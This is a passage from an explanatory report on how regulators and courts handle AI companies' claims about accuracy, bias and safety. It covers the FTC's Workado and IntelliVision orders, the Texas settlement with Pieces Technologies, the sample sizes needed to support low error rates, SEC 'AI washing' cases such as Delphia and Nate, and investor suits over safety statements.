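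The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claims about market-leading accuracy and millions of faces were false or misleading. It charged that the claims about bias and spoofing were false or misleading, or that IntelliVision had lacked evidence for them. Because "bias" can mean several things, a claim about it is less definite than a claim about a ranking or a count of faces.

Ferguson wrote separately about that ambiguity. An unbiased system might be one with equal error rates for every group, but the word could also refer to the developers' intentions or their care in avoiding artificial disparities. He did not want the FTC to choose a definition, but he thought IntelliVision had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation because it could have specified its meaning and did not. One reasonable interpretation was equal error rates, which the software did not have. The words "safe" and "aligned"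 are at least as ambiguous.

A claim of "zero" difference is also hard to support, because a test on a limited number of people can show that the difference between two groups is probably smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero. A company with good results could state the largest difference consistent with its data and name the groups it compared.

The order in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* lasts 20 years and requires "competent and reliable testing" for any claim about accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to spoofing. This is stricter than Evolv's order, which also accepts analyses, research and other expert evidence. IntelliVision must record:

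- the dates, methods and results of all its tests;
- how many images it used and, separately, how many different people appeared in them;
- any changes it made to the images, for example to simulate other angles or lighting;
- any information it collected about the subjects' demographics and skin tone;
- anything that contradicts the results or calls them into question.

The order does not set a sample size or list the groups that IntelliVision must test. Both depend on the claim. If the company says its software works for all ethnicities, it needs results from a suitably varied set of people, while a claim about one customer's employees might need much less evidence. As with any objective claim, the company must have the results before it advertises.

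### Workado's 98 percent accuracy

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. Until June 2024 its website advertised "98.3% accuracy" on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the figure to an undergraduate thesis in Norway.

The student thesis presented a publicly released model for detecting machine-written academic text. The model was trained on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado put it into its product without training or adjusting it further, and advertised the thesis's result for academic text. But Workado's users mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company never tested the detector on that kind of text. It also falsely claimed that the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

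The students had also published less flattering results. On a mix of human and AI non-academic writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent. It correctly identified AI writing only 53.2 percent of the time. Workado could have found these figures in the public test results it relied on for its advertising.

The two percentages measure different things, although the FTC called 53 percent the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content in its April 2025 press release. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly, so it depends on the mix of human and AI texts. If the students' non-academic test contained equal numbers of each, the model must have labeled about 96 percent of the human texts correctly to reach 74.5 percent overall while catching 53.2 percent of the AI texts. At those rates, its accuracy would be about 92 percent on texts that were nine-tenths human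 and about 57 percent on texts that were nine-tenths AI. The FTC said in its complaint that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" on AI-generated marketing text. That is fair for AI text alone, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human texts.

The final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, covers all of the company's AI-detection products for 20 years and requires no payment. Workado may describe how well a product works only if it already has competent and reliable evidence. It must keep its test data and the reasoning behind its choice of metrics. It must also keep any documents explaining why the data suit the product's expected uses, how it kept training examples out of the test, and how many errors of each type it found. These records would show whether Workado had again used test results from one kind of text to advertise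 performance on another.

The public may not see any of this. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's analysis of the proposed settlement, describes a requirement that the company post a statement about its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a "Public Statement" provision. The two advocacy groups that had commented on the DoNotPay settlement asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The agency declined, saying independent tests could count as evidence but the existing terms were adequate. It approved the order 3–0.

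### Pieces Technologies and the severe hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. A hallucination here is output that is incorrect or misleading.

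An earlier announcement was less clear. Pieces Technologies (2023) said that its software had written more than a million summaries with a "very low hallucination rate of <.001". This could mean fewer than 1 in 100,000 if the figure is a percentage, or fewer than 1 in 1,000 if it is a proportion. The announcement also did not limit the figure to severe or critical errors.

Texas concluded that Pieces' advertised hallucination rate was "likely inaccurate" and that the claims "may have violated" its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately, and it accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

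The two sides settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement that closed the investigation without a lawsuit. Pieces paid nothing, although state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If Pieces breaks the agreement, Texas can use the breach as prima facie evidence of a violation, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*. Such evidence is enough to establish a violation unless Pieces can rebut it.

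Under the five-year agreement, Pieces must either define any metric it advertises and disclose how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably discoverable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that make errors more likely. The FTC's orders against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado restrict what the companies may claim but do not require this kind of general warning.

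An error rate can mean very different things depending on how it is defined. If Pieces counted errors per sentence and an average summary had 20 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences would be about one per 5,000 summaries. Clinicians can also disagree about which errors are severe. In a trial of a different hospital tool, reported by Stanford (2026), a physician thought one AI-written summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that the patient had already completed a course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers decided it posed no risk. Pieces said in 2024 that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that the company was developing one. Bednarczyk (2026) still described structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries as "limited".

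### How many tests would support one error in 100,000?

Suppose a company wants to advertise fewer than one severe error in 100,000 outputs. If experts check a random sample of outputs and find no severe errors, how large must the sample be to support that claim?

Let *p* be the true rate of severe errors and *n* the number of outputs checked. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is:

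(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95 percent upper bound, the company finds the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a test this clean would happen less than one time in 20. For small values of *p*, the solution is very close to:

*p* = 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Setting *p* to 1/100,000 gives an *n* of about 300,000.

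Finding no errors in 100,000 outputs would not be enough to confirm the rate that Pieces advertised. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the company would still have a 37 percent chance of finding no errors in a sample that size. Such a result would rule out only rates above about three in 100,000. The Stanford trial had feedback on 100 summaries, with no reports of severe harm. If those summaries were a random sample, the upper bound would be about 3 percent, which is 3,000 times the advertised rate.

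The test has to be larger if the experts find even one severe error. To support the same claim, the company needs about 474,000 outputs with one error and about 630,000 with two. Even a product whose true rate was one in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, would have only a 22 percent chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a severe error.

Checking 300,000 summaries at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The cost of testing is one of the Pfizer factors, so a regulator might accept less evidence for a modest claim about a useful product. But a company that chooses to advertise a specific rate needs a large test to support it, and it can avoid that expense by advertising a rate that its data do support.

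The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every severe error. If they notice only half, finding none in 300,000 outputs supports an upper limit of two severe errors per 100,000 outputs rather than one.

Another problem is that summaries of the same patient may be right or wrong together. Pieces's first million summaries covered a little over 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If the software misreads a patient's history on Monday, for example, it may repeat the mistake on Tuesday. A company that checked 300,000 consecutive summaries would therefore have less evidence than the number suggests. Checking one summary from each of 300,000 patients would be better.

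### Why the result may not hold for new users

Even a test of 300,000 outputs with no severe errors supports the claim only for the mix of cases it sampled. If 99 percent of the summaries were for routine patients and 1 percent, or 3,000, were for patients in intensive care, then by the same rule the severe error rate in intensive care could still be as high as one in 1,000. If it were that high, and the software never made a severe error with routine patients, its overall rate on the test mix would be exactly one in 100,000.

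Suppose a hospital buys the software and uses half of its summaries in intensive care. The hospital's overall error rate will be one in 2,000, or 50 in 100,000, which is 50 times the advertised rate, even though the software is the same and the original test was honest. If the hospital also treats children and the test included none, the test can't show how high the error rate for children might be.

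A company can reduce this problem by testing each important group separately, but that requires many more tests. To show a rate below one in 100,000 for each of ten kinds of patient, it would need about 300,000 clean summaries for each kind, or three million in total. It could instead limit the claim to the patients it tested. Either approach requires the company to know who will use the product, so the records that Workado must keep about "expected use cases" are highly relevant to a claim about safety. A software update can also make an old result unreliable, because the new version may make different errors.

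### Where general-purpose models differ

Three of these products had a narrow task with a clear right answer. Testers know whether a bag contains a knife, whether two photographs show the same person, and whether a human wrote a particular paragraph, so they can count errors without arguing about each one. Pieces's software also had one main task, but people could disagree about which of its mistakes were severe.

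A general-purpose chatbot may write computer code, explain a tax form and answer someone who is thinking about suicide. Its developer can't take a random sample of future uses, because customers keep finding new ones. People also disagree about which answers count as errors. Detailed information about drug doses may help a nurse but endanger a teenager, and some harm develops over weeks of conversation in which no single answer looks seriously harmful. To report one error rate for all these uses, the developer must decide what to count and whether to count it per answer, per conversation or per user.

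Some users also try to make a model fail. The formula assumes test cases are random draws from ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then repeats it. A model could pass 300,000 ordinary tests and still give dangerous instructions whenever someone used a particular trick. IntelliVision's claim that nobody could fool its software with a photo or video had the same problem on a much smaller scale, since an impostor can try many photos.

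Chatbot safeguards also involve a trade-off like the one in Evolv's sensitivity settings. A chatbot that refuses every medical question will never give a wrong dose, but it will be useless to people with ordinary questions about their medicines. A developer that advertises both a low rate of harmful answers and a low rate of unnecessary refusals needs to measure them on the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

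Developers can still make narrower claims that they can prove. For example, a company could report how often a named version of its model gave a wrong dose in a random sample of pharmacists' questions, along with its definition of "wrong" and the number of answers checked. A regulator could assess that claim in much the same way as Workado's, but the result would be little evidence of how the model answers teenagers.

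## What did the SEC punish as AI washing?

Since March 2024, the SEC has brought AI washing cases against investment advisers, startup founders and a restaurant technology company.

Investors care about some facts that customers may not. A shopper whose app buys the right pair of shoes may not mind whether software or a clerk placed the order, but an investor in the app will, because paying a clerk for every order costs the company much more than running a program.

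### Which rules require proof of intent

The SEC relied mainly on antifraud provisions in the Securities Act of 1933, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Some require scienter, while others require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

| Provision | What it prohibits | What the SEC must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act, Section 206(1) | An adviser's scheme to defraud clients | Scienter |
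| Advisers Act, Section 206(2) | An adviser's practice that operates as a fraud on clients | Negligence |
| Advisers Act, Section 206(4), with the Marketing Rule | Untrue or unsupported statements in an adviser's advertisements | Negligence |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(1) | A scheme to defraud in the offer or sale of securities | Scienter |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through a false or misleading statement in the offer or sale of securities | Negligence |
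| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(3) | A practice that operates as a fraud on the buyer of securities | Negligence |
| Exchange Act, Section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5 | Fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of securities | Scienter |

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court relied on the wording of Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 to decide when the SEC must prove intent. Terms such as "device" and "scheme" suggest deliberate conduct, but Section 17(a)(2) has no such terms, and Section 17(a)(3) concerns the effect on the buyer.

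Suppose a chief executive tells investors that her company's software handles 95 percent of orders without human help, when the true figure is 20 percent. If she knew the true figure, the SEC could charge her under Rule 10b-5. If she copied the number from an old slide without checking it, she might only be negligent. The SEC could still use Section 17(a)(2), but only if she or the company obtained money or property through the statement when offering or selling securities.

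In either case, the statement must be material, which in securities law means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, although private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 generally do.

The Marketing Rule, which investment advisers have had to follow since November 2022, is the closest of these provisions to the FTC's substantiation requirement. An adviser may not advertise a material fact unless it reasonably believes it could substantiate the fact if the SEC asked. No equivalent rule covers companies in general, so the SEC usually has to prove that a company's statement was false or misleading. The Marketing Rule doesn't cover an AI developer that gives no investment advice, so the FTC may have an easier case against the developer's unsupported advertising than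 the SEC would.

The SEC has stronger remedies, however. It can seek a civil penalty for a first violation, which the FTC generally can't do under Section 5, and it can ask a court to make a defendant give up profits from a fraud. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a defendant who contests a fraud penalty has a right to a jury trial in federal court. The SEC can still settle such a case through its own administrative process.

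### Delphia's unused client data

On March 18, 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The settlements were the agency's first explicit AI-related actions against investment advisers, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024).

Delphia, based in Toronto, told people it could invest better by learning from its clients' personal data. In a December 2019 press release, it called itself the first investment adviser to turn such data into "a renewable source of investable capital", according to LexBlog. It also said it used machine learning to analyze the data its members shared and make investment decisions. Elsewhere it claimed its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big".

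Delphia had not used any of its clients' data to invest and had not created an algorithm that could. Mayer Brown reports that the company admitted this to SEC examiners in July 2021. Delphia kept making the claims anyway, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024). The SEC found false and misleading statements from 2019 to 2023 in Delphia's regulatory filings, in a press release and on its website.

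Delphia paid a civil penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged it with what LexBlog calls "negligent fraud", under Sections 206(2) and 206(4), and with violating the Marketing Rule and the rules on advisers' internal compliance. Delphia's conduct was arguably worse than careless, because it repeated a claim after telling its regulator that the claim was untrue. The lesser charge may therefore reflect settlement negotiations as much as the evidence, since companies are usually more willing to settle a case alleging negligence than one alleging intent.

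### Global Predictions and the "first regulated AI financial advisor"

Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, recommended investments through an interactive website. In 2023 it advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" and called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. According to Thomson Reuters, the firm's technology did not include such forecasts, and the firm could not produce documents to support its claim to be first.

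The word "first" made that claim risky, because proving it would have required Global Predictions to have a workable definition of an AI financial advisor and to search the firms that had registered earlier. The Marketing Rule requires an adviser to be able to support what it advertises, so the SEC did not have to do that research itself.

Some of the firm's other claims had little to do with AI. Its website listed $6 billion in assets under management, but its annual regulatory filing reported zero, according to Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters*. It also advertised tax-loss harvesting (selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill) but did not offer it. A clause in its contract improperly limited its liability to clients.

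Global Predictions paid $175,000, also without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty covered all these violations, so it is a poor guide to what the firm would have paid for the AI claims alone. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, nevertheless presented both settlements as AI cases. He said the firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not".

### Joonko and Rimar

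Three months later, the SEC sued Ilit Raz, who founded and ran Joonko, a startup that said it used AI to help employers find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC alleged that Raz had defrauded investors of at least $21 million, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan also brought criminal charges.

The alleged lies were mostly about Joonko's business. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, called the alleged scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". According to the SEC's complaint, Raz told investors that Joonko had more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American companies, and exaggerated its revenue and the number of candidates on its platform. When an investor grew suspicious, Raz allegedly produced falsified bank statements and forged contracts.

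As in the business-opportunity cases in Operation AI Comply, the alleged fraud did not depend on AI. Securities law also covers private companies. Joonko's shares did not trade on any exchange, but the SEC could sue because Raz had sold them to investors.

In October 2024, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, its owner Itai Liptz and board member Clifford Boro. They had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors. The SEC found that they had made false or misleading statements about using AI to trade automatically for clients, among other misrepresentations. They agreed to pay a total of $310,000 in civil penalties, and Liptz also had to give up money he had gained. The claim was much like Delphia's, but it misled people who were buying a stake in the business.

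### Presto's drive-through assistant

Presto Automation sold technology to restaurants, and its shares traded on Nasdaq until September 2024. Its main AI product, Presto Voice, took spoken orders at drive-through windows. Unlike Delphia's algorithm, Presto Voice existed and worked in restaurants.

The SEC's January 2025 order found that Presto had misled investors about the product in two ways. Presto did not disclose that the first units it deployed used speech recognition owned and operated by another company. It later introduced a version with its own technology and claimed that this version eliminated the need for human order taking, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help.

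Both facts matter a great deal to someone valuing the company, though they might not matter to a customer who received the right order. If Presto rents its speech recognition, the supplier can raise its price or sell the same technology to a competitor. If people must help with most orders, the company has to pay more of them as it adds restaurants, so its costs grow with its sales.

The order cited Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence. It also cited rules on the accuracy of public companies' reports and the internal controls behind them. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, partly because Presto had cooperated and taken steps to fix the problem.

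The SEC issued the order six days before the change of administration, so it was unclear whether the new leadership would also pursue AI washing. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), the agency had been filing a "flurry" of cases up to the end of Gensler's term.

### Nate's shopping app

The new leadership brought such a case within three months. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, whose app let people buy from almost any online store with one tap. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed these purchases and that people stepped in only for unusual cases.

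Saniger claimed that the app's automation rate was above 90 percent. According to prosecutors, it was effectively zero, and contractors in a call center in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand. He allegedly hid the true rate from most of his employees. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing.

The gap between those two rates greatly affects costs. If software completes 90 percent of 100,000 orders, workers have to handle the other 10,000. If it completes none, they handle all 100,000, which takes ten times as much labor. Prosecutors described what was effectively a call center, while an investor who believed Saniger would have expected a software company's profits.

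The SEC charged Saniger under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, and prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. These charges are far more serious than those against Presto, although both companies allegedly concealed human labor. The main difference is whether the government says it can prove that the defendant knew the claims were false. An executive who hides the true rate from employees presumably knows it differs from the rate investors were told.

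Startups often do by hand what they hope to automate later, and investors may accept this if they know about it. Nate could have truthfully told investors that people were placing the orders while its engineers built the software, though that would have been a weaker sales pitch.

### Why the SEC rarely had to test the AI

In nearly all these cases, the AI was missing, belonged to someone else or depended on people to do the work. The SEC could establish this from ordinary business evidence. Delphia admitted that it had no algorithm for client data. Presto's supplier could confirm who owned the speech recognition, and records of who handled each order would show how often people had to help. Joonko is the main exception, because the case against Raz was mostly about customers and revenue.

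None of this required the SEC to judge how good a model was. Delphia claimed to predict which companies would succeed, and testing that claim would have meant comparing its predictions with the market over several years and separating skill from luck. The SEC could skip that test because the system Delphia described did not exist. The SEC would have had a much harder case against an adviser that used client data as advertised but got mediocre results.

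Most of these statements made a factual claim about the business as well as a claim about capability. "Our AI completes your purchase" describes what the software can do, but it also implies that call-center workers aren't doing it instead. The SEC could disprove that implication with a list of contractors. A statement that a model gives safe answers often includes no such claim about the business, since the model may be real, belong to the company and run without human help, and still give harmful answers.

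Presto's case comes closest to a dispute about performance, but the settlement did not need to resolve how much human help a product can have and still be called automated. Many AI companies build on a model they license from another developer, and many employ people to check the output. Neither practice is deceptive in itself. A company could probably describe its product as automated if people corrected one customer order in a thousand, but not if they helped with most of them. The SEC's order sets no threshold between those extremes. A company can avoid the uncertainty by publishing how often people help and explaining what it counts as help.

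As with the FTC's consent orders, no judge reviewed the findings against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto. This matters more for a product like Presto Voice, which partly worked, than for a made-up algorithm, where a defense would be hard to imagine.

### SEC enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 specialists to replace its crypto and cyber unit. The new unit's priorities include fraud committed using AI. That June, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have restricted how brokers and advisers used predictive technology. Like the FTC under Ferguson, the SEC is making fewer new rules for AI but still acting against fraud.

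Recent cases fit the unit's focus on scams. In September, Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reported that hundreds of small investors had lost more than $15 million in schemes built around fake AI stock trading. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) described an SEC lawsuit over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. The SEC alleges that the AI trading signals never existed, and that two shell entities impersonated advisers at the financial firms Raymond James and Citadel Securities, recruited more than 300 people through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million.

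These cases count as AI washing because the defendants allegedly invented an AI product. They add little to the law on what an established company may say about a real one, because impersonating an adviser and taking clients' money is fraud whatever the software does.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 in fiscal 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Of the 348, 235 were standalone cases, which exclude actions such as barring someone from the industry after a conviction elsewhere. The SEC obtained orders for about $1.1 billion, down from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024. The enforcement division has lost hundreds of employees over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

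A 40 percent fall in two years makes it less likely that the agency will pursue a borderline claim. But the totals cover everything from insider trading to late paperwork, so they are weak evidence about AI washing. WilmerHale also reports that the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and want the staff to do more. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has given priority to fraud, harm to small investors and charges against individuals. Saniger's case fits the first and third of these priorities, but his investors were mainly professionals, not members of the public.

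In an interview with Reuters on October 30, 2026, Woodcock said the SEC is examining what AI companies themselves disclose to investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, "so that investors know what they're getting into", and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it.

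Technology shares had fallen that week after large companies revealed how much cash they were spending on AI. Investors were also worried about circular deals, which can make demand look stronger than it is. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that then uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. An SEC case about such deals would concern revenue and financial risk, and the agency could bring it without assessing what any model can do.

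The interview is evidence that the SEC is examining AI disclosures, but not that it has found violations. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) points out that Reuters did not name any company, filing or deal under examination. In November, Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that Woodcock's staff were looking for at least two kinds of AI fraud: scams that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI. Presto's case is of the second kind.

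Public companies have some guidance on AI disclosure. According to EconoTimes, SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would consider whether a company had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects and whether it described risks specific to its own business. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", explain how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on internal operations separately from its effects on consumers. Neither the staff statement nor the recommendation created new obligations. A required definition would make exaggeration easier to prove, because a company could no longer defend a claim by adopting a looser meaning of "AI" after the SEC challenged it.

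## How do courts treat statements to investors that a product is safe?

Investors often sue a company after its product injures people, because news of the accident tends to lower the share price. To prove fraud, they have to identify a statement about safety that was false or misleading when the company made it, and many statements about safety are too vague to qualify.

Suppose a company that makes robot forklifts tells its investors four things:

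- "Safety is our top priority." Judges usually dismiss claims over such vague assurances as puffery.
- "We believe our forklifts are the safest on the market." This is an opinion, and it can be wrong without being unlawful.
- "We expect injuries to fall by half next year." This is a forecast, and a federal statute protects many forecasts from private lawsuits.
- "Our forklifts injured nobody last year." This is a statement of fact. If it is false and material, investors have a good basis for a claim.

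### When an opinion is misleading

The leading case on opinions is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public in 2005, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law, but the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Investors argued that the statement of belief was untrue because the contracts were illegal.

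The Court disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But she described three ways an opinion can still make a company liable. The company may not hold the opinion. The opinion may contain a false fact, as when the forklift maker says its machines are the safest because each has two independent brakes, but they have only one. Or the company may mislead investors by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government takes the opposite view.

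An investor who reads "we believe our forklifts are safe" would probably assume somebody has tested them. If nobody has, or the tests went badly, the opinion could be misleading even if the chief executive sincerely holds it.

But a company does not have to disclose every doubt. Kagan wrote that investors would not expect to hear that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. By the same reasoning, leaving out one safety engineer's dissenting memo would seldom make a safety claim misleading. Investors must also describe the missing facts in their complaint, usually before they have seen any internal documents, and Kagan acknowledged that this is hard. The FTC, by contrast, can demand a company's evidence before deciding whether to bring a case.

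### When the safe harbor protects a forecast

Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects a company that identifies a statement as forward-looking if the company includes meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if investors fail to prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. In most courts, adequate warnings protect even a forecast that the company did not believe.

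The protection covers private suits but not cases brought by the SEC. Congress also excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Nor does the protection cover facts that a company mixes into a forecast. If the forklift maker says it has fixed a brake defect and therefore expects fewer injuries, investors can still sue over the claim that it fixed the defect.

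### Boeing, Vale and Massey Energy

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A month later, Boeing issued a press release assuring the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, according to the SEC, an internal review had found that the plane's flight-control software posed an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing had begun redesigning it. Boeing left both facts out of the press release and picked out details from an Indonesian report that pointed toward pilot error and poor maintenance. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

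In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle with the SEC, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million. The SEC charged them only with negligence, and neither admitted or denied the findings.

A reasonable investor could have understood Boeing's assurance to mean that the company knew of no serious problem, because Boeing was answering passengers and airlines who were asking whether a particular plane was safe to fly. Boeing gave that answer while withholding what its own engineers had found. Taken alone, the assurance sounds like sweeping praise that courts ignore.

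The SEC sued the Brazilian mining company Vale after its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety, and that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained some of the certificates by fraud. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

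The dams had certificates, so Vale's second statement may have been literally true. The SEC argued that it was still misleading because of how Vale had obtained the certificates. The FTC made a similar argument about Evolv's supposedly independent test report.

In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by investors in Massey Energy, which ran the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. For years Massey had reported a favorable "non-fatal days lost" rate, a measure of how often injuries keep miners off work. The investors alleged that the true rate was much worse. The judge also refused to treat Massey's general statements about its commitment to safety as puffery, because the company had promoted its safety record repeatedly and backed it with figures. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, later settled for $265 million.

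Prosecutors had less success with a vaguer statement that Massey made to investors after the explosion, that it did "not condone any violation" of federal mine-safety rules. They charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, with making false statements about safety. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards but acquitted him of the charges over what the company had told investors. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so the acquittal does not mean that a civil suit over the same words would have failed.

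In all three cases, the accident led to official investigations that uncovered internal records, which investors or the SEC could compare with the company's statements. Harm from an AI system may not produce such evidence. A chatbot can give thousands of people bad advice without any single event that a government agency would investigate.

### Cigna, Tesla and General Motors

The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". In January 2016, the federal agency that runs Medicare found serious failures in Cigna's Medicare plans and stopped it from enrolling new customers in them. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York called their case "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and upheld its dismissal.

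Cigna's statement was factual in that the company either had such policies or did not. But the court thought no reasonable investor would take it as a promise that the policies were working. Cigna had surrounded it with remarks about how complex and changeable the rules were, which suggested caution. The investors also cited Cigna's code of ethics, which stressed the importance of acting with integrity, but the court called that language a textbook example of puffery.

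The same court had reached a different result five years earlier in a case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. In the prospectus for its initial offering, JinkoSolar described pollution-control equipment at its factories and monitoring teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing. The court held that such a detailed description could mislead investors into thinking the company had pollution reasonably under control, even though it had never promised perfect compliance.

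A developer that tells investors it "has policies to reduce the risks of AI" is in much the same position as Cigna. If it describes particular tests, staffing levels and monitoring systems, its position is closer to JinkoSolar's, and it could be liable if it knows these measures are not working. The case law may therefore give companies a reason to publish less of the detail that many people in AI safety want from them.

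In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors said Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated how safe the company's driver-assistance software was and how soon it would drive without human help. The statements they challenged included a claim that driving with the software was "safer". A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024. The judge found that some of the statements were forecasts or corporate optimism. For others, the investors had not alleged enough facts to show that the statements were false when Tesla made them, or that Musk had acted with scienter (intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness).

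A claim that a product is "safer" can be tested, so it isn't necessarily puffery. But anyone challenging the claim needs a comparison that contradicts it. Crash rates per mile can mislead, because drivers tend to use driver-assistance software on highways, where crashes are less frequent. A few well-publicized accidents don't show whether the software makes the same trip safer or more dangerous. Massey's investors could dispute a specific injury rate, whereas Tesla's had news of crashes and investigations.

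Investors in General Motors sued over similar claims about its Cruise robotaxis. They challenged statements that the cars were "safer than human drivers" and truly "driverless", according to Shah, Riper and Nasta in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*. The court dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let one proceed, the claim that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed. That claim resembles the SEC's case against Presto, which also concerned how much work people were doing.

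### How many investor suits concern safety?

Two consulting firms have counted class actions over AI. In CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), economists at Charles River Associates identified 87 such suits filed from 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. The annual number rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Most of the suits made several kinds of allegation, so the categories overlap:

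| Allegation about AI | Suits out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Misstated demand for AI products, or the revenue from them | 67 |
| AI washing | 37 |
| Concealed limitations or failures | 25 |
| Inadequate disclosure of risks | 24 |
| Misstated research or investment | 19 |
| False claims about tests or validation | 7 |
| Understated costs | 6 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 |

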